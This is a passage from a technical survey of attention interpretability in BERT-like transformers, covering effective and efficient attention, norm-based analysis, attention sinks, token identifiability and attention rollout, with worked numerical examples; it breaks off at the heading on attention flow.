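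An analyst can treat weak directions as null by raising the threshold below which a singular value counts as zero. To measure the rank of T, Bhardwaj and colleagues set this threshold to the largest singular value multiplied by the precision of the computer's arithmetic and by the larger of the number of tokens and the token dimension. With vectors of 512 numbers, as in their usual encoder, the threshold is about 1/16,000 of the largest singular value. In the example with nearly equal value vectors, the smaller singular value is about 1/2,000 of the larger one, so it counts as non-zero and the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1. With a threshold of 1/1,000 of the largest singular value, the weights would become almost equal.

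Bhardwaj and colleagues' threshold is meant to catch rounding errors and doesn't measure whether a direction matters to the network. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) addresses a related problem in the learned weight matrices of language models, where it calls the exact null space "brittle". Its method treats a direction as null if the direction is weak compared with the strongest one and, together with all weaker directions, makes up only a small share of the total. An analyst could apply a similar rule to the value vectors of a single text, but the effective weights would then no longer reproduce the output exactly. If s is the largest singular value discarded, a head's output can change by up to s at each position. Whether such a change is small enough depends on the layers above.

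The bias in the value vectors also needs care. BERT adds the same bias vector to every value vector, as in the formula (xW_V + b_V)W_O that *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) gives for a transformed token. Brunner and colleagues leave the bias out of their notation, and Naim and Asher assume that it is zero. With standard attention, omitting the bias is harmless because the weights sum to one, so the head adds it exactly once whatever the weights are.

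Effective weights need not sum to one, so the matrix that defines the projection has to include the bias. Suppose a head adds a bias of 5 to the values 1, −1 and 0, giving 6, 4 and 5. With the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the output is 5.2. The effective weights computed without the bias are (0.1, −0.1, 0), and applying them to the biased values gives only 0.2. These weights sum to zero, so the bias of 5 drops out of the result.

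With the bias included, the effective weights are about (0.405, 0.270, 0.338), which do give 5.2. Code that takes the value vectors directly from BERT includes the bias automatically, but code that multiplies E by W_V leaves it out. In its analysis of decoder models, *Beyond Components* (2025) describes fixing this by appending a constant 1 to each input vector and adding the bias to the weight matrix as an extra row.

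The example also shows a weakness in the definition. Adding a bias changes the effective weights from (0.1, −0.1, 0) to three fairly similar positive numbers, even though the bias adds the same vector to the output at every position, whichever tokens the head attends to. The same set of valid attention rows gives the head's output with or without the bias.

### Do Sun and Marasović's maps include padding?

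Many of the texts that Sun and Marasović used are too short for effective attention to differ from standard attention, yet their attention maps changed a lot. The MRPC examples that Brunner and colleagues measured have 26 to 92 tokens, and STS-B consists of pairs of mostly short sentences.

The percentages that Sun and Marasović report for their five classes of map give a lower limit on how many maps changed. On STS-B, the classes that grew gained 34 points in total, so at least 34% of the maps moved to a different class, if the percentages for standard and effective attention describe the same maps. The minimum is 30% for MRPC and 8% for SST-2. If the value vectors are independent, each of these maps would have to come from a text of more than 64 tokens, which is conceivable for MRPC but hardly for STS-B.

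Padding could explain the discrepancy. Graphics cards process a batch of texts in parallel, and all texts in a batch must have the same length, so programmers add padding tokens to the shorter ones (McCormick, 2020). A mask makes the attention weights on these tokens practically zero, but BERT still computes a value vector for each of them.

If the value matrix includes padding, it can have a large left null space even for a short text. For example, suppose a text has two tokens with the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights 0.7 and 0.3. The vectors are linearly independent, so the effective weights are the same as the standard ones. If we add a padding token with the value vector (1, 0) and a weight of 0, the effective weights become 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Half of the first token's weight has moved to the padding token, although the padding token contributes nothing to the output.

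There are some signs that this happened. In their appendix, Sun and Marasović define d_s as the maximum length of the input, not its actual length, and give it as 512 for BERT-base. They ran their experiments with a maximum of 128 tokens and otherwise used the default settings of the Hugging Face library. *run glue*, a script that uses this library for the same collection of tasks, pads every text to 128 tokens by default. This doesn't prove that they used the script or that they kept the padding when they computed the null space. Checking their public code should settle both questions.

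If padding did enter the value matrix, the effective weights for a sentence would depend on the maximum length the programmer chose. A sentence of 20 tokens could have one effective map when padded to 128 tokens and another when padded to 512. Some of the additional block maps might then separate the text from the padding, rather than separating the two sentences as Sun and Marasović suggest. This would fit the block maps of SST-2, which are puzzling because its inputs are single sentences. But it doesn't explain why only 4% of the standard maps of STS-B are block maps, even though its texts are also short.

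The lower weight on [SEP] would be less certain too. Brunner and colleagues found a similar drop in longer Wikipedia segments, so padding is unlikely to be the whole cause, but it could have changed the size of the drop in Sun and Marasović's results. Repeating the analysis without padding would show how much of the difference remains.

A separate problem is that the standard-attention figures for RTE and QNLI may contain a copying error. If they do, one of the two tasks has no reliable baseline.

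### Efficient attention

Naim and Asher want identifiable weights that also form a probability distribution. Their efficient attention therefore removes only the part of each attention row that has no effect on the head output and whose entries sum to zero. The efficient weights are the projection of the row onto the span of the columns of T and the all-ones vector. Two valid attention rows have the same efficient weights if and only if they give the same head output.

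One can also compute efficient attention by subtracting the average value vector from every value vector, finding the effective attention for the centered vectors, and adding 1/d_s to every weight. Adding the same bias to every value vector doesn't change the efficient weights, because subtracting the average removes it. A token whose value vector equals the average has an efficient weight of 1/d_s, whatever its standard weight is.

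The table compares three ways of choosing a row of weights. The last column is for the row with the smallest sum of squares among those whose weights are non-negative, sum to one and give the original output.

| Values | Standard weights | Effective attention | Efficient attention | Smallest valid row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.433, 0.233, 0.333 | 0.433, 0.233, 0.333 |
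| 6, 4, 5 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.405, 0.270, 0.338 | 0.433, 0.233, 0.333 | 0.433, 0.233, 0.333 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.485, −0.485, 0 | 0.818, −0.152, 0.333 | 0.97, 0, 0.03 |

#### Negative weights

Naim and Asher claim to prove that efficient attention never has negative weights. The last row of the table is a counterexample. Its standard weights are all positive and sum to one, and three tokens with one-dimensional values are enough for the weights not to be unique. The removed part is (0.162, 0.162, −0.323), which sums to zero apart from rounding and contributes nothing to the output when multiplied by the values 1, −1 and 0. Subtracting it leaves the second token with a weight of about −0.152.

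The proof uses induction on the number of tokens. It is correct for two tokens. The step from n tokens to n + 1 expresses the last entry in terms of the others and applies the result for n tokens to the rest, but the remaining entries no longer meet that result's conditions. In the counterexample, the first two efficient weights sum to 0.667 instead of 1, and the first two entries of the removed part sum to 0.323 instead of 0.

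The counterexample isn't unusual, since one of this head's efficient weights is negative whenever the output is above 2/3 or below −2/3. Negative weights should also be common in BERT. At 128 tokens, efficient attention adds only 1/128, about 0.008, to every weight, whereas the projection typically turns a standard weight of 0.6 on one token into weights of about ±0.03 on the others. No published work seems to have corrected the claim.

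Efficient attention also assigns weight to tokens whether or not they contribute to the head's output, though the average token's share is small in a long text. The third token has a value of 0, so it contributes nothing to the output, and effective attention gives it a weight of 0. Efficient attention gives it 0.333 in every row of the table. In the last row, its standard weight is only 0.01, and no valid attention row with the same output could give it more than 0.03.

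The smallest valid row is a probability distribution and is unique for a given output and set of values, as Naim and Asher wanted. Finding it requires an optimisation for each attention row instead of one matrix multiplication for the whole map. Brunner and colleagues mention constraining the weights in this way, but point out that the weights would then still contain parts that have no influence on the output. Choosing the smallest row is also still a convention, since, like effective attention, it splits the weight evenly between two tokens with the same value vector.

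One could avoid the convention by reporting a range for each weight. For the third token, the range is 0 to 0.8 with the standard weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 0 to 0.03 with (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Only the second range is narrow enough to support a claim about the token's weight. Two tokens with the same value vector and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would each have a range of 0 to 1.

#### The three experiments

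Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on four text-classification datasets. They used Wiegreffe and Pinter's architecture, which has a single attention layer between an encoder and a decoder, rather than BERT or another full transformer. They argue that the mathematics also applies to full transformers. The identifiability result does, but the experiments can't show how efficient attention would change BERT's attention maps.

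In the first experiment, Naim and Asher replaced the standard weights with the efficient ones and compared the predictions. The algebra guarantees that the predictions are the same, so the experiment is a check on the implementation. The typical difference (root mean square) was 0.02 or 0.03, which they attribute to calculation errors. That is large for rounding error, since single-precision arithmetic is accurate to about seven digits. The difference was largest on SST, a dataset of single sentences that probably have fewer tokens than the encoder's vectors have dimensions. In that case, the efficient weights should equal the standard ones and the difference should be practically zero. Padding or the rank threshold may also have affected these results.

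The second experiment used Wiegreffe and Pinter's method for finding adversarial weights, which differ from the original ones but lead to similar predictions. Naim and Asher report that the two sets of weights have nearly the same efficient attention. Another measure in their appendix supports this less clearly. It is 0 for identical weights, about 0.71 for perpendicular rows of equal length, and 1 for opposite ones. Between the efficient attention of the original and adversarial weights, it was 0.15 on AG News, 0.29 on SST, 0.33 on IMDB and 0.70 on 20 News. Naim and Asher consider this measure less robust, and on 20 News the adversarial predictions also differed substantially from the original ones, but on IMDB the predictions agreed closely.

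The theory doesn't predict that the effective weights will match in this experiment. Two sets of weights have the same effective version if they give the same attention output with the same value vectors. A similar final prediction is a much weaker condition, because the decoder can assign very different vectors to the same class.

For the third experiment, Naim and Asher replaced each attention matrix A with 1 − A and found that both the efficient weights and the predictions changed. They conclude that different efficient weights lead to different predictions. But each row of 1 − A sums to the number of tokens minus one, or 99 for a text of 100 tokens. Unless they rescaled the rows, the decoder received a vector far outside its usual range, so a changed prediction is unsurprising. Different efficient weights guarantee a different attention output but, for the same reason as before, not a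 different prediction.

### Use in recent work

Neither method seems to have become a standard tool. The 2025 study of differential attention uses the same calculation as effective attention, but for a different purpose. Other recent studies keep the standard weights and combine them with the value vectors. For example, *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* compares standard attention with a version that multiplies each weight by the length of the token's transformed vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also use the vector's direction.

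## Large weights on small vectors

An attention weight measures how much a token contributes only if all the value vectors are about equally long. Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether this holds in BERT, and proposed measuring the length of the whole contribution, A_ij T_j, instead:

‖A_ij T_j‖ = A_ij ‖T_j‖

The double bars denote a vector's norm, or length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Kobayashi and colleagues call this norm-based analysis. They include BERT's value bias in T_j.

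Suppose a position gives a weight of 0.8 to [SEP], 0.1 to "dog" and 0.1 to "the", and the three value vectors have lengths of 1, 12 and 2. The weighted lengths are then 0.8, 1.2 and 0.2. On a heat map, [SEP] has eight times the weight of "dog", but the vector that "dog" adds is 50% longer than the one [SEP] adds.

In head 4 of layer 2, the head with the most variation, vector lengths range from 0.96 to 12.66. Most heads vary much less. Averaged over all heads, the standard deviation is 22% of the mean, so typical lengths lie between 0.78 and 1.22 times the mean. Within this typical range, a vector with weight 0.2 can end up longer after weighting than one with weight 0.3, but a weight of 0.1 is too small to overtake 0.8.

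Most of the variation in the length of value vectors comes from the heads' own matrices. Layer normalisation keeps the vectors that enter a layer at similar lengths, with an average standard deviation of 12% of the mean. The value and output matrices then stretch some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others in every head that Kobayashi and colleagues examined. A token therefore gets a short value vector mainly because its input vector points in a direction that the head shrinks.

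### Short vectors at [SEP], long ones at rare words

For their main experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 of Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia segments, averaging 122 tokens each, through pretrained BERT-base. In each layer, they compared the total weight on four groups of tokens with the total weighted length. The weights showed the familiar peaks at [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation, but the weighted lengths of these three groups were generally small.

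This is because large weights on these tokens tend to go with short vectors. The table gives the rank correlation between weight and vector length, which would be −1 if a larger weight always went with a shorter vector. The middle column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of an attention map that each group occupies.

| Tokens | Share of the map's cells | Correlation of weight and length |
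|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.8% | −0.34 |
| [SEP] | 1.6% | −0.69 |
| Full stops and commas | 8.4% | −0.25 |
| All others | 89.2% | −0.06 |

The small totals are sums over groups of very different sizes. If every token contributed equally, the two [SEP] tokens would supply only 1.6% of the total. So although the result shows that weights greatly exaggerate the role of [SEP], it doesn't show that one [SEP] contributes less than one ordinary word.

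Frequent words also have short value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues reconstructed BERT's training data to count how often each word occurs, and averaged each token's weight and vector length over all 144 heads. The correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and its vector length was 0.75, so rarer words have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and weight was only 0.06.

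BERT limits the contribution of common, uninformative words mostly through the length of their vectors, which a heat map of the weights doesn't show. Without special tokens, full stops and commas, a word's rarity has a correlation of 0.69 with vector length and 0.28 with attention weight. Rarer words therefore also receive somewhat more weight, so Kobayashi and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the weights play no part.

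### A check against human word alignments

BERT comes with no independent record of how much each token contributes. Translation allows a partial check, because people can mark which source word corresponds to which translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and examined the attention from English words to German ones. After combining the heads of a layer, they matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, or the largest weighted length. They compared these matches with human annotations.

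The network generates its translation one word at a time, so each step involves two English words, the one it takes as input and the one it should output next. When the input is "a" and the output should be "student", the early layers attend to "ein" and the later ones to "Schüler". Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tried assigning each step's attention either to the input word or to the output word. The table shows the alignment error rate (lower is better), averaged over five training runs.

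| English word matched | Layers | Weights | Weighted lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to be produced | Mean of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| About to be produced | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Just read | Mean of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Weighted lengths do better in every row. The best result, 25.0, falls between those of fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0), two standard alignment programs. Much of the gain arises because, as in BERT, the token that marks the end of the sentence receives large weights but has a short vector.

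Whether the match is with the English word just read or the one about to be produced affects the error more than whether alignments are taken from weights or weighted lengths. For the best layers, choosing the better word lowers the error of the weights by 18 points, while switching from weights to weighted lengths lowers it by 5 or 6. A large weighted length doesn't reliably indicate a good alignment. The layer with the largest average weighted length is the best one when the match is with the word just read, but its error rate is 83.0, far worse than the mean, when the match is with the word about to be produced.

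Another remedy is to filter out the distracting tokens. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds large weights on language tags and punctuation in NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, and recommends removing these tokens before extracting alignments. Filtering is simpler than computing vector lengths, but the analyst has to know in advance which tokens to remove.

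### Attention as a way to do nothing

Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to [SEP] as a "no-op" when its function doesn't apply at some position. The short vectors at [SEP] are consistent with this, because weight placed on them adds little to the head's output.

Clark and colleagues used gradients to measure how much a small change in each attention weight affects BERT's error in predicting masked words. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for attention to [SEP] become very small. They infer that attending more or less to [SEP] doesn't substantially change what BERT predicts.

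The formula for a head's output shows how this result relates to vector length. Let g_i be the gradient of the error with respect to the head's output at position i. The gradient with respect to a single weight is then

g_i · T_j

The gradient can't be larger than the length of g_i times the length of the value vector T_j, so a short value vector at [SEP] makes the gradient small whatever the attention weight is. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured are a likely cause of Clark and colleagues' result, so the two findings aren't fully independent evidence.

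The weighted length uses both factors in the formula, A_ij and T_j, while each gradient omits one. Clark and colleagues' gradient omits A_ij. The gradient of the head's output with respect to the value vector omits T_j, and Kobayashi and colleagues criticise gradients of this kind because, like attention weights, they ignore the size of the vector.

The weight on [SEP] matters even when attention to it is a "no-op", because it controls how much other tokens contribute to the head's output. Clark and colleagues' gradient describes a change in one weight while the others stay fixed, which softmax doesn't allow because the weights must sum to 1. Suppose [SEP] has a value of 0, "dog" has a value of 4, and each has a weight of 0.5. The output is 2, and the gradient for the [SEP] weight is zero. If the weight on [SEP] rises to 0.9, the weight on "dog" falls to 0.1 and the output drops to 0.4. An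 analysis that leaves out [SEP] and looks only at the most-attended word would treat the two cases as the same.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) reports that one attention head in BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, behaved differently on different texts. In some texts, almost all of the head's attention weight went to [SEP], full stops and commas. Their value vectors were small, so the head added almost nothing at any position. In other texts, some of the weight went to ordinary tokens, and the head changed the vectors at only some positions.

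### Why softmax leads to this pattern

A softmax row has to sum to one, so a head can't reduce all its weights at once. To add almost nothing, it has to give nearly all the weight to a token with a short value vector. [SEP] is convenient because it is in every input.

Giving one token nearly all the weight requires a large gap between its score and the others. In a text of 128 tokens, a token receives 99% of the weight only if its score exceeds all the others by about 9.4. To cut the others' share by another factor of ten, the gap must grow by 2.3, and to cut it to zero, the gap would have to be infinite. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that training keeps pushing towards larger gaps and produces extreme values elsewhere in the network. In BERT, these outliers appear in a few dimensions of the feed-forward output, and more than 97% of those in layers 10 and 11 occur at [SEP], full stops and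 commas. Their earlier paper, *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021), suggested that such outliers carry over into the products of queries and keys and direct most tokens' attention to [SEP].

They tested the explanation by pretraining BERT-base again with two other forms of attention, each giving heads a different way to do nothing. One stretches the softmax weights slightly and cuts them off at zero. With the setting in the table, any weight below about 0.03 becomes exactly zero, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens outputs zero. The other keeps softmax but multiplies each head's output by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1. Perplexity measures how poorly BERT predicts masked words. The last column gives the perplexity after the network's numbers are rounded to 8 bits, which works badly if some values are extreme.

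| Attention | Perplexity | Largest value in attention output | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 4.41 | 20 | 4.55 |
| Gated | 4.45 | 39 | 4.65 |

The extreme values nearly disappear and the predictions are no worse. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation between weights and lengths, because it comes from changing the supposed cause. However, it is direct evidence about the outliers and only indirect evidence about the weights. In Bondarenko and colleagues' example maps, heads with the new forms of attention still add almost nothing at some positions.

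### Attention sinks in later models

Research on attention sinks has since extended the question to many other networks. Under the definition in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a sink's attention weight must be high out of proportion to the information the token contributes, so one can't identify a sink from an attention map alone. The survey also gives a numerical criterion, which flags tokens whose total incoming attention exceeds the average by a large factor, for example 1,000. A factor of 1,000 can't work for BERT, because every row of attention weights sums to one, which makes the average total 1, and no token can receive more than 512 in a text of 512 tokens.

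Most experiments on the role of softmax use decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks don't appear in models of up to a billion parameters that use sigmoid attention, whose weights needn't sum to one, instead of softmax. *Softpick* (2025) measures the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. This share is 48% with softmax, 24% with a variant that adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that the weights can sum to less than one, and 5% with gated attention. Gated attention still uses softmax, so the sum-to-one rule doesn't produce sinks by itself, but it seems to do so when a head has no other way to switch off.

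In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) analyzes an artificial task in which a network must output the average of the content so far at a position with a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proves that a single softmax layer that does this with a small enough error must put nearly all its weight on the first token, making it an attention sink, at every position without the trigger. If much of the weight went to ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, and the layer couldn't compute their average when the trigger appeared. For networks with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. A layer that uses a rectifier (which sets negative scores to zero) instead of softmax can solve the task without a sink.

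The theorem doesn't apply directly to BERT, where every position can attend to the whole text. A BERT head could also produce zero by attending to ordinary tokens whose value vectors cancel, as 1 and −1 do with equal weights. But those weights would have to be different for every text, while [SEP] is always available. The argument therefore helps explain BERT's pattern but doesn't prove that it is unavoidable.

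Results for one kind of model may also not hold for another. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink at GPT-2's first token to three components, including a learned bias in the queries and the first layer's processing of the position vector. Sinks also appear in models that lack one or another of these components, so the paper concludes that no single mechanism explains them all. The sink's position varies too. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that, like BERT, attend in both directions. It finds sinks in the middle or near the end of a text, some of which move as the model generates output.

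In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) interpret sinks as fixed reference points that stabilise the geometry of the vectors, not only as a way to absorb unused weight. They describe three kinds of reference frame, one of which is bidirectional. This interpretation is compatible with the measurements in BERT, because a token with a short value vector can still have a key that matters for comparing the scores of other tokens. But Ruscio and colleagues report only a correlation between reference frames and sinks, whereas Bondarenko and colleagues changed the attention mechanism and observed the effect.

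### Norms compared with effective attention

Norms and effective attention both greatly reduce the prominence of [SEP], but norms correct for short value vectors, while effective attention corrects for value vectors that are linear combinations of others. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to tokens with the value vectors (0.001, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors are independent, so the effective weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, although the first token adds almost nothing to the output. The weighted lengths are 0.0009 and 0.1, which reflects the first token's small contribution. When two tokens have the same value vector, effective attention gives them equal weights, while the weighted lengths stay in proportion to the original weights.

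Norms have two practical advantages over effective attention. Kobayashi and colleagues found that norms differ from standard attention in both short and long texts, whereas effective attention normally makes no correction up to 64 tokens. Norms also need no singular value decomposition, so Sun and Marasović suggest them as a way to avoid the computation that effective attention requires. But an analyst can't tell from norms whether other weights would have given the same output.

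#### The disagreement over [CLS]

The three groups agree about [SEP] but not about [CLS]. In the head that Brunner and colleagues examined, [CLS] lost its effective attention, but this did not happen in Sun and Marasović's models. Kobayashi and colleagues found that both tokens contribute little, although the tendency for large weights to go with short vectors is only half as strong for [CLS] (−0.34) as for [SEP] (−0.69).

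These results conflict less than they seem to, because a token with a short value vector can still have a large effective weight. If the value vector of [CLS] is short but points in a direction that no other token shares, [CLS] has a small weighted length but keeps its effective weight.

The number of [SEP] tokens may also matter. A pair of texts contains one [CLS] but two [SEP] tokens, which probably have similar value vectors. In a long enough text, effective attention would then divide their combined weight about equally between them. Sun and Marasović used the largest weight when a text contained the same special token more than once, so this division alone would make [SEP] seem to lose weight. This would also fit their one exception, SST-2, where [SEP] kept its position. SST-2 inputs are single sentences with only one [SEP], which Kovaleva and colleagues also give as the reason for the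 larger [SEP] weights on this task. Adding the weights on the two [SEP] tokens, instead of taking the larger one, would test this explanation.

The models and texts also differ. Kobayashi and colleagues studied the pretrained network on Wikipedia, and Sun and Marasović studied fine-tuned networks on mostly shorter inputs. Settling the question would require applying both measures to the same networks and texts, which nobody seems to have done.

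### Direction and cancellation

A vector's length does not measure its direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the weighted vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). Their lengths are 3, 3 and 1, so the third token ranks last. But the first two vectors cancel, so the head's output is (0, 1), exactly what the third token contributed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights take direction into account and would be 0, 0 and 1 for the three tokens.

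Neither answer is right for every purpose. Removing the first token's contribution changes the output from (0, 1) to (−3, 1), so that token matters, as the length of its contribution indicates. The lengths are wrong only as a description of what makes up the output.

Heads in the same layer can also cancel each other out, when one adds a vector for a token and another subtracts it. Kobayashi and colleagues account for this by summing a token's weighted vectors across all heads before taking the length, as they did in the translation experiment. The resulting length for the whole layer can be much smaller than the individual heads' lengths suggest.

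Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the bias that BERT adds after the output projection, because a fixed vector does not depend on the relations between tokens. They do include the value bias when they measure length, although it is also the same for every token. If three tokens have the values 1, −1 and 0 and the attention weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weighted lengths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0 without a value bias, and 3, 1.2 and 1 with a value bias of 5.

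Including the bias makes sense for judging whether a head does nothing, because the bias is part of what the head adds, but it makes less sense for measuring how much information comes from a particular token. If the vector at [SEP] is short because the part computed from the token cancels the bias, that part is about as long as the bias.

A long vector can point in a direction that the rest of the network hardly uses, or be much shorter than the vector that the residual connection carries. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure goes only as far as the output of attention, but later work extends it to the whole layer.

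## From one layer to many: when a position no longer stands for its word

Attention weights, effective weights and weighted lengths all describe what one position passes to another within a single layer. By layer 8, the vector at the position of "dog" may contain information from much of the surrounding text. A claim that [CLS] draws on the word "dog" in layer 8 therefore needs evidence that the vector still represents "dog", or a method that traces its contents back to the input.

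### Recovering a word from its vector

Brunner and colleagues examined this in pretrained BERT-base, using the 408 development examples of MRPC (21,723 tokens). For each layer, they trained a map from hidden vectors back to input vectors and tested it only on texts not used in training. They counted a token as identified if its own input vector was the one in the text nearest to the map's output.

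A linear map identifies 93% of tokens from the last layer's vectors, whereas guessing would identify 1.7%. A small network with a hidden layer does about equally well, so the linear map already recovers most of the information about token identity in those vectors.

The test is easier than it sounds, because the map only has to pick the right token out of the 58 in an average example, not out of BERT's vocabulary of 30,000. The input vector also includes the position vector, so the map could identify the token by its position in the text. Brunner and colleagues reply that tokens remain identifiable through the last layer, although other research indicates that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it. Predicting the token's vector without the position vector would be a cleaner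 test.

How BERT stores a word's identity also changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 identifies fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12, but one trained on layer 12 works well on all earlier layers.

### A word's share in its own vector

For their other measurement, Brunner and colleagues used Hidden Token Attribution, their gradient-based measure of each input word's share in a hidden vector. The table shows a word's share in the vector at its own position.

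| After layer | Median share of the position's own word | Positions where another word has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Nearby words contribute most of the rest on average, although the share from distant words grows in the later layers. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep larger shares in their own vectors than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do.

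The two measurements can both be right. In the last layer, the linear map fails to recover the word for 7% of tokens, while another word has the largest share at 30% of positions. So for roughly a quarter of all tokens, the map recovers the word even though the vector is more sensitive to a different one.

Suppose each word is coded as +1 or −1, and the vector at a position has two coordinates. The first is 0.1 times the code of the position's own word, and the second is 0.9 times the code of a neighbour. The position's own word has a share of only 10%, but the sign of the first coordinate always identifies it. A word can be identified if its part of the vector can be separated from the rest, however small that part is, and BERT's 768 coordinates provide plenty of room to keep the parts separate.

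A word's share also depends on how many other words there are. If a vector's gradient has length 1 for its own word and 0.1 for each of 57 others, its own word's share is only 15%, although that word has ten times the effect of any other. An even share among 58 tokens would be 1.7%, so a median of 10.7% is still about six times that. Text length doesn't fully explain the small shares, because Brunner and colleagues found only slightly larger ones on CoLA, whose texts average 11 tokens.

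A share of 10.7% measures how sensitive a vector is to very small changes in its own word, relative to the other words, not how much of its information comes from that word. The measure uses only the lengths of the gradients, so two words that push a vector in opposite directions both count in full. Changing a word can also change where other positions attend, and this effect is included in the word's share even if none of the word's own content moves.

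Brunner and colleagues' results support their conclusion that mixing casts doubt on the usual reading of an attention map as "how much a word attends to another word". "Dog" is usually still recoverable at its position in layer 8, but a head's value matrix projects the vector there to only 64 dimensions. Those dimensions may hold information from "dog", from its neighbours, or from both, and the attention weight is the same in each case.

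### What a head reads and where it came from

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied Hidden Token Attribution to individual heads. They used 1,800 MNLI examples of at most 64 tokens each, a limit chosen so that non-unique weights would not affect the results. For each head, they computed the share contributed by each vector entering the layer and, separately, by each original input word. They then correlated both sets of shares with the head's attention weights.

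The weights agree closely with the shares of the vectors entering the layer, with a Pearson correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. But their correlation with the shares of the input words is below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median is below 0.25 in the last four layers.

The close agreement within a layer, which Pascual and colleagues treat as validation of the gradient method, follows almost inevitably from the mathematics. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient of a head's output at position i with respect to the vector entering at position j is A_ij W_V. Since W_V is the same for every token, the size of this gradient is proportional to the attention weight, regardless of the length of the token's value vector. The proportionality can fail only because changing the input also changes the attention weights. The high correlation is therefore not evidence against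 Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that large weights often fall on short vectors.

The fall in correlation with depth is more informative, because the heads, texts and weights are the same in both comparisons. Pascual and colleagues give an example of how attention weights can mislead. Heads attend mostly to earlier tokens in the lower layers and mostly to later ones in the higher layers, and the German and Arabic versions of BERT show the same trend. Yet when they traced contributions back to the input, those from earlier and later tokens were much more balanced from about layer 4. The later tokens have already absorbed context from their left, so a head that attends to the right also collects information from the left.

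The five visual patterns that Kovaleva and colleagues described mostly disappear when attention is traced back to the input. Only the block pattern, attention within each of two sentences, remains visible, and only up to layer 4. Heads with vertical stripes at [CLS] and [SEP] draw broadly on the input tokens. Pascual and colleagues infer that BERT stores general context at [SEP] and that these heads retrieve it.

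The shares can't show this, because they sum to one even if the head's output is tiny. The value vectors at [SEP] are usually short, so a head that attends mostly to [SEP] may add almost nothing. Its broad input shares would then describe where a vector with little effect came from.

### Attention rollout

Gradients between hidden vectors are slow to compute. In *GlobEnc*, a 2022 study of BERT, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues needed about two hours to compute them for 256 sentences, compared with five seconds for all their measures based on weights and vector lengths. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, needs only the attention weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for explaining predictions, still lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers.

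The algorithm has three steps:

1. Average the attention maps of all the heads in each layer.
2. Replace each averaged map A by 0.5 A + 0.5 I, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Multiply the resulting matrices, with the later layers on the left.

The 0.5 I stands for the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write a layer as V + A V = (A + I) V, where the rows of V are the vectors entering the layer. Dividing A + I by two makes each row sum to one again.

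Take two layers and two tokens, with these averaged maps:

A₁ = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.5, 0.5]]

A₂ = [[1, 0], [0.4, 0.6]]

Allowing for the residual connection gives

Â₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.25, 0.75]]

Â₂ = [[1, 0], [0.2, 0.8]]

and the rollout is

Â₂ Â₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.32, 0.68]]

In layer 2, the first position attends only to itself, so a heat map of that layer shows no link between it and the second word. But 0.4 of what the position holds came from the second word in layer 1, and the rollout carries this share to the top layer. If the rollout did not allow for the residual connection, the share would be 0.8.

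The matrix product adds up all the paths between an input word and a top position. Two paths connect the first word to the second position at the top. One goes through the first position in the middle (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12) and the other through the second (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2), for a total of 0.32.

Rollout would be exact in a network where each layer only added the attention-weighted average of the incoming vectors to the vector already at each position, without value matrices, normalisation or feed-forward blocks. In the example, each top vector would then be four times the rollout-weighted sum of the input vectors. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) likewise describes rollout as a simplified model that keeps only the attention process and identity matrices for the residual connections.

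### Attention flow

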